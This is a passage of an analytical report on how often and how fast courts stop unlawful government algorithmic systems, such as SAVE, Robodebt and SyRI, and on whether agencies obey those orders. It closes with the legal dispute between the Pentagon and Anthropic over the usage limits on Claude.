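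Both readings are plausible for the citizenship code, which is plainly information about citizenship. The majority's reading is harder to apply to the other data the agencies exchange. Social Security also tells DHS whether the person has died, and supplies the full Social Security number if the state had only the last four digits. The number helps identify the right person, but it does not show whether she is a citizen.

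The justices also disagreed about harm. The majority thought Sooknanan's order would impede the federal government in helping states run the midterms. Jackson compared the majority's analysis to a seesaw with weight on only one side. She wrote that burdening "even a few lawful voters" outweighed the "nonexistent harm" to a government prevented from doing something it probably had no authority to do, as quoted by Stella in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*.

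Whether blocking the new version harmed the government depends largely on the legal dispute. If the 1996 law authorised that version, blocking it stopped DHS from doing its job, and if it did not, DHS lost nothing it was entitled to. But a citizen whom a state wrongly removes from the voter roll is harmed whichever side is right about the statute. Jackson therefore has the stronger argument about harm, even if one thinks the majority was probably right about the law.

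### The weeks before the election

The stay came 39 days before the vote. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, which already limited how they could use SAVE. *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026) reports that the Justice Department argued states could still remove individuals whom the federal government had flagged as suspected non-citizens. Jackson expected states to carry out individual checks at most before November and saw this as a "bright side" of the order's timing, according to Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System*.

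The number of people states checked or removed in those weeks is unclear. The 90-day limit probably reduced it greatly. But the limit did not undo earlier cancellations, and most of the checks for which there are figures took place before the June ruling. A citizen who lost her registration in 2025 and had not noticed would still have needed to register again before the vote.

### An appeal with the system running

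When the Court grants a stay, it predicts who will win, quickly and with less argument than in a full appeal, and it can later change course. In August 2026 it lifted an injunction against another of Trump's orders, which restricted the delivery of mail ballots to people on a federal list. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges*, the justices warned that their ruling did not make every step under the order lawful and that "time will tell". In September they blocked the plan, Talking Points Memo reported.

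But a stay can determine what happens before a final judgment. Sooknanan's ruling kept the new SAVE switched off for 95 of the 491 days between its launch and the Supreme Court's order. For four states, the ruling kept it fully off for only about two weeks. A later judgment can't change which registrations states checked before the 2026 midterms.

When the D.C. Circuit refused the stay, it also expedited the appeal and gave the two sides ten days to propose a schedule. The appeal was apparently still undecided at the end of November 2026. If the League wins, DHS will not have to switch the system off immediately, because the Supreme Court's stay also covers any further appeal to that court.

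## How often courts stopped the systems, and how long it took

Each of the nine systems in the table either lost in a court or tribunal or shut down during a lawsuit. Six stopped for at least a day. Three of those stayed off, as far as the evidence shows, but only one, the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI, ended because judges ruled against it after a contested hearing. Adverse rulings came a median of 34 months after agencies started using the systems.

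| System | First use | First adverse ruling | Months between | What happened next | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | March 2017 (tribunal) | 20 | Continued until November 2019 | Closed in June 2020 |
| Home-care formula, Arkansas | January 2016 | May 2018 | 28 | Banned for 147 days, then properly adopted | Replaced in January 2019 |
| Budget formula, Idaho | July 2011 | March 2016 | 56 | Continued, but people could keep higher earlier budgets | No replacement by 2026 |
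| SyRI, Netherlands | January 2014 | February 2020 | 73 | Government gave it up without appealing | Not revived |
| Visa streaming tool, Britain | 2015 | None | – | Suspended in August 2020, before a hearing | Redesign promised, result unclear |
| Live facial recognition, South Wales | May 2017 | August 2020 | 39 | Paused; trials resumed in March 2022 | Expanding in March 2026 |
| hessenDATA, Germany | 2017 | February 2023 | 62–73 | Continued under limits, then under a new law | In use in September 2026, second complaint pending |
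| ChatGPT and humanities grants, US | March 2025 | May 2026 | 14 | Had already finished in April 2025 | Agency reinstating grants in June 2026 |
| Expanded SAVE, US | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 | Switched off, then restored in September 2026 | Appeal apparently pending in November 2026 |

Measuring some of these delays required judgement. Robodebt's ends with Terry Carney's decision, the earliest with an exact date, although other tribunal members had started to reject the method in 2016. SyRI's starts with the law that authorised it, although Dutch agencies had tried a forerunner earlier. In Idaho, judges had objected to the department's letters before one of them ruled on the formula itself. For Hesse, only the year of first use is clear, so the delay is given as a range.

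### Sorting the outcomes

- Two systems ended without a direct successor: Robodebt and SyRI.
- One ended with a replacement planned: the British visa tool.
- Three resumed or continued after changes: the Arkansas formula, facial recognition in South Wales and hessenDATA. Arkansas then replaced its formula within about three months.
- One continued while waiting for a replacement that never came: the Idaho formula.
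- A higher court restored one: SAVE.
- One had finished before judgment: the use of ChatGPT on humanities grants.

Six of the nine systems stopped for at least a day. Idaho's formula and hessenDATA kept running, and in the grants case there was nothing left to stop. Four of the six stopped for at least a year, while Arkansas had its formula back after 147 days and DHS had SAVE back after 95. The four include South Wales, where Covid-19 may explain part of the halt.

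Three systems stopped for good, or two if a redesigned visa tool counts as the same system. The Arkansas formula could also be included, but the state retired it after the judge had lifted the ban.

Of the three systems that ended permanently, two (Robodebt and the visa tool) ended because the government gave in to a lawsuit before a court had ruled, so a count of judgments alone would leave them out.

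Three more systems were challenged in court, but no court had ruled against them. The High Court upheld the London police's facial recognition policy in April 2026, the German Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint about police data analysis in North Rhine-Westphalia, and the complaint about Bavaria's platform was still pending in September. Including these, six of the twelve systems stopped for a day and three for good.

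### Where the time went

The eight delays range from 13 to 73 months, with a median of 34 months. That median depends partly on counting a tribunal decision as Robodebt's first adverse ruling. If we instead count the first court order against Robodebt, in November 2019, the median rises to about 46 months. The six systems that stopped did so after a median of about 46 months in use.

The two fastest rulings came in 2026 and concerned systems that agencies had started using in 2025. This is weak evidence that courts are getting faster, because slow cases about 2025 systems would still be pending, with no final delay to measure yet.

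The months of first use, lawsuit and adverse ruling are all known for six cases: Arkansas, Idaho, SyRI, South Wales, the humanities grants and SAVE. In these cases, a combined 91 months passed between first use and the lawsuit, and another 132 between the lawsuit and the ruling, for a total of 223 months.

The lawsuit was the largest cause of delay in this group, and in every case except SyRI it took longer than the wait before it. The length of the lawsuits mattered because the software usually kept running in the meantime. No interim order switched off any of the nine systems for everyone. Idaho's order came closest by restoring everyone's earlier budgets, while the Arkansas order covered only seven people.

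The SAVE case was delayed mostly because the court refused interim relief. The two sides then argued the whole case, which took another 217 of the lawsuit's 265 days, according to the chronology in the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). By September 2026, the new version of SAVE had flagged 28,635 voters as potential non-citizens, according to government figures that NPR reported. The challengers complained that the government had still not released an error rate.

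Late discovery was the second-largest cause of delay, after time in court. SyRI had been lawful on paper for 50 months before anyone sued, and the visa tool had been in use for at least 54. Adding the visa tool to the six dated cases would put late discovery first, with at least 145 months before a lawsuit compared with 134 in court.

The third cause of delay is rulings that protect too few people. Robodebt lasted 32 months after Carney's first decision, mainly because that decision settled only one person's debt. Narrow rulings delayed fewer shutdowns than late discovery did, but the delays they caused probably affected the most people.

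The fourth source of delay was slow repairs, which were a serious problem only in Idaho. Ten years after losing in court, the state still had no new formula, the longest delay of any kind among the nine cases.

Appeals by the agencies did little to postpone a halt. The Australian department, the Dutch government and South Wales Police all chose not to appeal. The government's appeal in the SAVE case brought back a system that had already stopped.

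### Two studies of abandoned systems

Nine cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but two larger studies provide context. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) at the Data Justice Lab identified 61 automated systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. They asked experts in each place for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and recorded every factor that seemed to have led to each decision. They also studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people. Most of the research took place in 2020.

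Legal action, which the researchers defined broadly, played a part in 19 of the 61 cases (31 per cent). Nine of these involved city councils that had voted to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten (16 per cent of the total) were not all lawsuits against agencies, since one was a state's case against the technology company IBM and another was an information commissioner's formal complaint.

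The most common factor was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 cases. Criticism from civil society contributed to 26 and critical media coverage to 24. A case could have several factors, so a lawsuit may have mattered partly because it produced documents that journalists reported on, or because it made officials examine their own results more closely.

Legal pressure probably mattered more for systems already in use. Redden and colleagues counted 31 of these, of which 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. They do not say how many of the 18 involved a court. The other 30 cases were bans in advance, pilots and projects that never got past development, so perhaps nobody was in a position to sue.

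In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns, including failed ones, against algorithms run by companies and governments. They found candidates through three databases of AI incidents, experts and web searches, then chose well-documented cases that covered a range of uses. They stopped adding cases when they found no new themes. By the end of 2023, 24 of the 40 algorithms had been abandoned somewhere and 16 had not.

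Owners chose to stop most of the 24 systems themselves. The researchers found that court rulings and enforcement by regulators took significantly longer, often several years, and were expensive. In Idaho, the participants' lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach the settlement.

The comparison is a little unfair to courts, because the voluntary withdrawals include chatbots that companies took down within days or weeks of public complaints. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them, which are the kind that lawsuits tend to concern. There are exceptions, such as the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020. Following protests, the authorities dropped it about a week after the results came out, sooner than any court case could have forced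 them to.

The researchers also found that passing a specific ban takes far less time and money than fighting over an older law in court. That may be true once a legislature takes up the question, but Redden and colleagues note that the city bans in their study followed years of campaigning.

The *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*, the table of cases behind the 2024 study, lists six systems as abandoned "in a court": SyRI, hessenDATA, the Arkansas and Idaho formulas, software that rated teachers in Houston, and facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. But Hesse and Idaho kept using theirs, and Arkansas soon had its formula back. The São Paulo metro introduced a new facial recognition system within the year and said that it complied with the law. That leaves SyRI and the Houston software, which the school district gave up in a settlement. By this stricter count, courts or court settlements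 ended two systems for good among the 40 campaigns.

The two studies and the nine cases overlap, so they are not independent evidence. SyRI, for instance, appears in all three. Redden and colleagues date SyRI to 2014–2020, while the database gives 2018–2021, even though the judgment came in February 2020. The database's years are therefore a poor basis for calculating delays.

### Why none of this gives the odds of stopping an unlawful system

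Researchers could calculate the chance that a court will stop an unlawful system only if they had a list of all unlawful systems, including undiscovered ones. They cannot compile that list from lawsuits, campaigns or cancellations. Redden and colleagues describe how hard it is even to find out which systems governments use, and recommend public registers.

Suppose that agencies in a country run 100 unlawful systems. People discover and challenge 20 of them, and 12 of those stop. A study of lawsuits would find a success rate of 60 per cent. A study of cancelled systems would find only the 12 that stopped. Neither study could show that the actual chance of an unlawful system stopping is 12 per cent.

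Leaving out unchallenged systems therefore makes courts look more effective than they are. Leaving out systems still in use has the same effect if readers treat the cancellations as a success rate, which Redden and colleagues do not do. The 2024 study reduces this problem by including algorithms still in use. But all 40 of its algorithms had critics organised enough to leave a public record, so the share abandoned, 24 of 40, is probably also too high for algorithms in general.

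Another bias makes the counts understate the effect of litigation. An agency's lawyers may persuade it to abandon a project because they fear a lawsuit, or a government may quietly drop a system after a letter from a claimant's solicitor. If 30 more projects in the imaginary country ended this way, the threat of litigation would have prevented more unlawful systems than the lawsuits stopped, but those projects would not appear in any of the counts. The counts can just as easily miss reviews like those at other Dutch agencies after the SyRI judgment.

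The estimated share of cancellations that involve legal action could be too high, because court cases produce public documents and are easier for researchers to find than decisions made in internal meetings. It could also be too low, because researchers can miss confidential settlements.

The nine cases are themselves a biased sample, because several are well known for the agency's persistence. A system that an agency switched off the day after receiving a claim would attract less attention. This makes courts look weaker and slower than they may usually be. But the delays exclude pending cases, which makes the median too short. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

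The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) has a newer count, limited to how long broad court orders last. It covers American federal policies of all kinds, few of them about software. In 34 cases between January and June 2025, federal courts issued injunctions that blocked a policy for everyone. A year later, 14 of those injunctions were still in effect.

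The 41 per cent figure understates how many of the policies were still blocked. In two more cases an injunction for a nationwide class had the same practical effect, in two a court had cancelled the policy outright, and in one the Supreme Court had struck it down. In four others the government had agreed to stop. In 23 of the 34 cases, then, the policy was still blocked for everyone or the government had dropped it, so SAVE's return after three months was not typical of broad orders against the federal government. But all 34 cases started with a judge willing to block the policy, so the count leaves out challengers whose requests for interim relief failed, like the League of Women Voters in November 2025.

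### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

Federal judges in three cases had blocked a presidential order that would deny citizenship to some children born in the United States. Each injunction protected every affected child in the country, including children whose families had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, decided on 27 June 2025, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that such injunctions probably go beyond the power that Congress gave federal courts in 1789. They reasoned that neither the English courts of that time nor early American courts issued anything similar.

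An order that gives the plaintiff complete relief can incidentally benefit people who did not sue. In Justice Barrett's example, a judge orders a neighbour to turn down the loud music she plays at night, and the whole street gets quieter even though only one resident sued. With software, an agency can usually limit the relief to the plaintiff. It can take one person's name out of a matching program, or calculate one allowance by hand, and still run the program on everyone else.

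The government argued that broad injunctions are lopsided, because challengers need to persuade only one judge in the country while the government must win every case. It also argued that they push judges into rushed decisions on important questions. Justice Jackson replied in dissent that without them, people who cannot afford to sue remain subject to a policy that courts have found unlawful. Her concern applies especially to benefits software, since many of the people it affects are poor or ill.

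The decision still allowed other options, including class actions. The people who bring a class action must show that the group is too large for everyone to join the lawsuit, that its members share common questions, that their own claims are typical, and that they will represent the others adequately. A challenge to a single formula applied to thousands of people is well suited to a class action, because one judgment about the formula can settle the main question for all of them. However, if the class loses, the judgment binds every member.

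Another option is vacatur, the cancellation of an agency's action, which the justices expressly left undecided in a footnote. A state may also be able to show that only a broad injunction would remedy its own losses. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) adds lawsuits by associations on behalf of their members, and argues that the Trump administration has repeatedly described the CASA ruling as much broader than it is. The lower courts seem largely to agree. According to the Congressional Research Service, several have refused to extend the ruling's limit to class actions or vacatur.

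All four American rulings in the table would still have been possible under *CASA*. A state court banned the Arkansas formula, and *CASA* applies only to federal courts. The Idaho and humanities cases were class actions, and Judge Sooknanan vacated SAVE. Federal courts also issued broad injunctions in 16 more cases in the year after *CASA*, including one against transfers of taxpayer data to the immigration authorities. The pace was much slower than before *CASA*, when there were 34 in about five months, but the president also signed fewer executive orders, and some challengers probably switched to class actions or vacatur.

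*CASA* matters most for someone who sues alone and cannot use one of these routes. Even if that person wins, the federal government can argue the same point again when someone else sues. The Congressional Research Service also warns that if an injunction protects only the person who sued, the government can accept the loss without appealing and keep applying the policy to everyone else, so the question never reaches a higher court. This happened with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt. In the dispute over the citizenship order, the US government's lawyer assured the justices that the government would appeal its defeats, and it did.

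## Whether agencies obey court orders

No agency in the nine cases openly refused to obey a judge. Judges held two agencies in contempt, one in Arkansas and one in Idaho, but a higher court reversed the Arkansas finding, and the Idaho judge called his decision a close one. Partial or late compliance is more common than open refusal and harder for judges to detect. Since 2025, judges have found many violations of court orders by the US federal government, mostly in cases about immigration, spending and staffing rather than software.

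### Forms of non-compliance

Open defiance is the easiest form of noncompliance to recognise, because the agency admits it is not following the court's order. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), a study of court cases that the legal website has since updated, lists one example. The government had violated an injunction's 30-day processing deadline and told the judge that it did not intend to do anything about it.

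Even when an agency openly refuses to follow a ruling, it may offer a legal argument. In December 2025 Judge Sunshine Sykes ruled against a policy of holding immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official insisted that the ruling was not binding, and the government kept denying detainees a chance of release (Thanawala, 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, Associated Press). An appeals court later held that Sykes had probably exceeded her authority by requiring bond hearings nationwide.

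An agency can delay by accepting an order but repeatedly asking for more time. *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo, 2018) describes a judge who spent six years revising his orders before the federal health department clearly explained benefit denials to people on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. An agency may lack staff or need them for other legal duties, but it may also be delaying to avoid an order its officials dislike, and the judge often can't tell which.

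An agency can also read the order narrowly, as Arkansas did with the words "properly promulgated". In a more recent dispute, a judge permanently blocked the Education Department from discontinuing grants for school mental health workers. The department then limited the initial funding to six months, and its lawyers said the order did not forbid this. California and 15 other states said the limit circumvented the injunction.

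Sometimes an agency replaces the banned policy with a similar one. After a judge blocked a halt to offshore oil drilling in 2010, the Obama administration issued a new one with much the same effect. The judge found the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the finding. Cato Institute's *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Jewell* describes a brief in which the libertarian think tank warned that under this approach the government could rename a banned rule and keep enforcing it. Software makes this easy, since an agency could adjust a few weights in a risk score, call it a new version, and argue that the order covered only the old one.

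The remaining form of noncompliance is a breach that nobody notices. One employee can search a database in seconds, and the only evidence may be in the agency's own computer logs.

An agency can obey a ruling and still keep applying the policy to people the ruling doesn't cover. American lawyers call this non-acquiescence, and Parrillo left it out of his study. The Australian government responded this way to the tribunal's Robodebt decisions.

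Conflicting orders can make it unclear whether an agency has disobeyed. In the SAVE case, the challengers argued in EPIC's *Motion to Enforce Judgment* (2026) that DHS was violating Judge Sooknanan's order by following the Florida court's, and that DHS had created the conflict itself by settling with the states. The dispute lost most of its practical importance in September, when the Supreme Court let DHS restore the whole system.

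### How contempt works against federal agencies

Parrillo studied what happens when an agency does not comply and the judge rejects its excuses. Appeals courts usually avoid the larger questions about contempt, so he and his research team also searched trial court records. In a database of judicial opinions, almost all of them from after 1945, he found 67 lawsuits in which a court had held a federal agency or official in contempt. He then searched docket sheets, the lists of filings in each case, from about 1990 onwards and found 1,437 lawsuits with contempt proceedings against an agency or official, about one a week. Fifteen of these included contempt findings he had not already counted, bringing the total to 82.

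At most 82 of the 1,437 lawsuits, or fewer than 6 per cent, led to a finding. The true share may be lower, because the findings cover a longer period than the lawsuits and some may have come from other cases. Requests that did not lead to a finding may still have had an effect, because some agencies complied before the judge ruled.

In 43 of the 82 cases, the judge imposed no penalty or only made the agency pay some of the other side's legal costs. In the other 39, the judge tried to go further, and 21 of those penalties survived. Penalties were less effective than that count suggests, because 11 of the 21 were fines on individual government lawyers, referrals for professional discipline, or rulings against the agency on a point in the case.

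Judges tried to fine agencies in 13 cases, but higher courts or similar bodies blocked ten of the fines. The other three were tiny, and nobody appealed. In four cases a judge jailed an official or credibly threatened to, but no official spent more than a few hours in custody. In 1951 an appeals court came within two days of jailing the Secretary of Commerce. Supreme Court justices postponed the sanction, and the plaintiffs then settled for much less than they had sought.

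Parrillo thinks a contempt finding still has force because it shames officials. They work among people who believe the government must obey courts, and the Justice Department lawyers who represent them depend on their reputation with judges. He quotes an earlier report that found senior managers at the Environmental Protection Agency worried about contempt and took it personally, although the danger was "not real". In another case, the Food and Drug Administration complied shortly before a contempt hearing. The judge said he had hoped it would, because he did not know what he would do if he held the agency in contempt.

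This is good evidence that officials fear contempt, though it doesn't show how many violations that fear prevents. Parrillo warned in 2018 that the fear could weaken. A contempt finding is shameful partly because violations seem rare, and members of one political party might stop seeing a finding against their own side as shameful. There are signs of this now. In 2026 a Minnesota judge imposed a civil contempt fine in an immigration case, and Daniel Rosen, the government's chief lawyer in the state, called it "a lawless abuse of judicial power", according to The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet*.

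### Counts from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 The Washington Post published a review of 337 lawsuits against the second Trump administration. Courts had ruled against the government in 165 of them, according to Scottish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases*. In 57 of those, or 35 per cent, the government faced accusations of defying or frustrating the court. Newser's headline, *Review of Cases Shows Administration Ignoring Rulings* (2025), presented these accusations as findings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote more carefully that Trump and his appointees "were accused of flouting the courts".

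The Associated Press used a stricter test in its review of the administration's first 15 months, which Thanawala reported in May 2026. It counted only lawsuits in which a trial judge had ruled that the government was violating an order, and found at least 31, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the government's actions. Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents had appointed seven. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in a full term of other recent administrations.

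The White House replied that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that it would keep complying with lawful ones. In court filings, Justice Department lawyers generally disputed that the government had disobeyed, often by arguing about what an order meant. Higher courts helped the government in 15 of the 31 cases, but in some of those they allowed the policy or limited the judge's response without finding that the government had complied. An agency must normally obey an order until a court lifts it, even if it expects to win the appeal. The government eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases.

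Just Security reached a similar total, 34 cases by March 2026, but used a looser test that included cases in which a judge only expressed concern about compliance. It also did not compare the total with the number of orders issued. Both counts leave out lawsuits by individual immigrants in detention, which are far more numerous. By June 2026 Just Security had found non-compliance in at least 740 of those lawsuits.

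Many of the 740 came from Minnesota. On 28 January 2026 the state's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, published a list of 96 orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had violated in 74 cases since the start of the month. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) acknowledged that busy judges had compiled the list in a hurry. Schiltz recounts in the court's *Tobay Robles v. Noem Supplemental Order* (2026) that Rosen told him by email that the list wildly overstated the problem.

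Schiltz then asked each judge to recheck the cases and had court clerks check the results. They found mistakes that "cut both ways", according to the Kiowa County Press. The corrected list had 97 violated orders in 66 cases, almost the same number of orders as before. The court also found 113 violations in 77 other cases, most of them after the government had promised to do better, according to Raw Story's *Irate judge threatens criminal contempt against ICE for repeatedly defying court orders*. Rosen had based his criticism on the first 12 of about 75 cases.

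The Minnesota list shows that violations were frequent, but it does not give the total number of orders, so it cannot show what share ICE violated. Some violations probably resulted from overload. Schiltz wrote that the administration had sent 3,000 agents to the state without preparing for the hundreds of lawsuits that would follow.

The Associated Press's figure of one in eight is the most useful of these for judging how often the federal government disobeys court orders, because judges found the violations and the figure counts only cases with an order to violate. It cannot be applied directly to algorithmic systems or to agencies in other countries, and it omits undiscovered breaches. For example, when the Post published its review in July 2025, the Social Security Administration had already broken a court order in ways that its own lawyers did not learn about until five months later.

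### Social Security data: what happened while the order stood

DOGE, the office that cancelled the humanities grants, also had a team at the Social Security Administration (SSA). In February 2025 two unions and an association of retired people sued in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, arguing that SSA was unlawfully giving the team access to millions of people's records.

On 20 March Judge Ellen Hollander issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that barred the DOGE team from personal data. On 17 April she replaced it with a longer injunction and also ordered the team to delete the identifiable personal data it already had, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. The Supreme Court paused the injunction on 6 June. The two orders were in force for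 78 days, based on the dates in *Motion for Discovery* (2026), filed by the challengers' lawyers at Democracy Forward.

On 24 March SSA's head, Leland Dudek, told the court under oath that the agency had revoked the team's access to personal data. Almost ten months later, on 16 January 2026, the Justice Department filed a correction, which the challengers' lawyer Alethea Swift (2026) forwarded to the appeals court. It describes three events while the first order was in force:

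- On the morning of 24 March, a team member searched for personal data in SSA's copy of its master file, for the last time at about 9:30. SSA cut off the team's access at about noon and then filed Dudek's statement.
- On 26 March, SSA gave a team member access to ten parts of a database that contained personal data. It withdrew the access on 2 April, and the team member had not used it to view any personal data.
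- On 9 April, SSA gave a team member access to a call centre profile that included personal data. It withdrew this on 11 June, after the Supreme Court's stay. In January 2026 it still did not know whether the team member had looked at the data.

SSA had told the people who received access in March and April about the order. The Justice Department described the team's conduct only as "potentially" non-compliant. The searches on 24 March look like a clear violation, because the order was already four days old. The two later grants of access also appear to have violated it, even if nobody used them. But the evidence so far does not show that the team disregarded the order entirely.

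The most alarming disclosures concern the weeks before the order. On 3 March, a team member copied a senior DOGE adviser on an email with an encrypted file, which SSA believes held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. From 7 to 17 March, team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers SSA had not approved for this. This conduct did not violate the order, which had not yet been issued, but it meant that the government had given Hollander an inaccurate picture of how well SSA controlled its data. If DOGE still had copies in April, the injunction required it to delete them, but SSA did not know that copies might exist.

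A team member had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results in some states. He sent the agreement to the group on 24 March, the day of Dudek's statement. SSA has not seen evidence that the group received any SSA data.

SSA discovered all this itself. It reviewed records it had obtained in or after October 2025, and found the agreement with the political group in November during an unrelated review. It told the Justice Department on 10 December, and the department told the court five weeks later. A whistleblower had raised concerns about DOGE's handling of Social Security data months earlier, and the agency had denied them, according to *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (Office of Rep. John Larson, 2026).

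By then the Supreme Court had ruled for the government without this information. The law professor Steve Vladeck counts six material misrepresentations to the trial court, five in sworn statements by SSA officials and one in a Justice Department brief. The department says SSA believed the statements when it made them. In April 2026 a federal appeals court voted nine to six to cancel the injunction, because the challengers had not shown irreparable harm. But the majority also called the government's admissions "alarming", which Hollander noted when she let the challengers demand documents and testimony.

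The government asked Hollander to reconsider. In the Social Security Administration's *Defendants’ Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order* (2026), it argued that the case was moot because the DOGE team no longer existed, that the lawsuit was about giving the team access and not about what the team did with the data, and that there was "no evidence" that anyone had used the call centre profile to view personal data. The argument about access has some merit, since the challengers had not amended their complaint. The argument about evidence adds little to SSA's earlier statement that it did not know. Hollander refused on 26 June 2026.

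### What a judge would need to check

In a later essay based on trial court records, Parrillo (2019) found that the main difficulty in compliance disputes is that the judge lacks information about why an agency has not fully complied and whether it could do more. When the dispute involves software, the judge may not even know whether the agency has complied. American courts also generally presume that officials have acted properly and seldom let challengers demand evidence beyond the agency's own record of its decision.

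The easiest check is a sworn statement, but Dudek's statement shows how one can be accurate and still mislead. SSA had cut off access by the time it filed the statement, but the statement omitted the searches that morning, and SSA granted new access two days later. In a better statement, the person who checked the system would describe what they examined, list every account and known copy of the data, and acknowledge what they still did not know. The agency would also have to update the statement while the order was in force.

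The judge could compare the statement with logs, the automatic records of who used a system and what they did. Some logs record only that someone opened a program, which would not show whether they looked at anyone's data. Useful logs record each search and each file someone copies out. The people under the order must not be able to edit the logs, and the agency has to start keeping them before the dispute, because nobody can recreate them later.

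Whether an agency has switched software off is the easiest thing to verify. For a system like SAVE, an inspector could submit an invented voter's details and see whether the system returns an answer. The inspector would also need to look for a second copy of the program and for lists the agency had already downloaded. The system still affects people after it stops running if officials keep using an old list of flagged voters.

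Deletion is harder to prove, because the inspector has to show that no copy exists anywhere. An agency can delete the main file and still have backups, spreadsheets and email attachments. SSA could not open the encrypted file from 3 March or find out whether its data were still on Cloudflare's servers. Sworn statements from outside companies and former employees would help, but an inspector cannot search every personal laptop. The same problem arose after a judge ruled in October 2026 that the government's personnel office had unlawfully given DOGE access to employees' data. The challengers were still seeking to have any copies kept by DOGE staff deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). A court may also need to keep a sealed copy as evidence, since complete deletion would destroy the proof of what the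 agency took.

To verify that an agency has stopped using a machine-learning model, an inspector needs to know where the model runs. If it runs on the agency's own computers, the inspector can check which programs use it and whether anyone has copied it. If the agency uses a commercial chatbot, the best evidence is the supplier's record of the agency's accounts. But an official could still use a personal account or another chatbot, so the inspector would also have to examine how officials reached a sample of decisions. In the humanities grants case, the government's first set of documents did not mention ChatGPT.

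Judges rarely have the time or expertise for this work, but they can appoint an independent monitor, such as the special master in Idaho. Parrillo cites a 2015 case in which a judge appointed one to investigate non-compliance by the CIA, and another in which a court required daily progress reports from the Interior Department. Close supervision may force the agency to take staff away from other legal duties, and a monitor with access to personal records is another possible source of leaks. A judge could limit both problems by starting with sworn statements and logs, and sending in a monitor only if those conflict or leave important questions unanswered.

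## What the record means for oversight of advanced AI

Most systems that judges have examined were formulas, matching programs or narrow recognition software. The main court case involving a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) is the dispute between the US military and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The government wanted to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government four weeks later. Both courts ruled on whether the government could exclude a supplier, not on whether any military use of Claude was lawful.

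### Two limits on the use of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the military typed into the model.

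In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected to a supplier holding what he called "veto power" over military operations. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to declare it a supply-chain risk or to use a law on essential production to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was indispensable.

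Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same afternoon and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and a different court reviewed its use of each. The older statute, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic challenged its designation under that statute, along with the orders of 27 February, before Lin. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,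 can review decisions under it. The two authorities are separate, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to that court, so the company had to win in both courts to clear its name with the Pentagon.

Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. In her final ruling of 27 August, she held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and that they had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk.

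The government's changing story counted heavily against it. On 17 March Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Michael had also emailed Amodei about a new contract the day after the formal designation, writing, "I think we are very close here."

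The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation, two to one.

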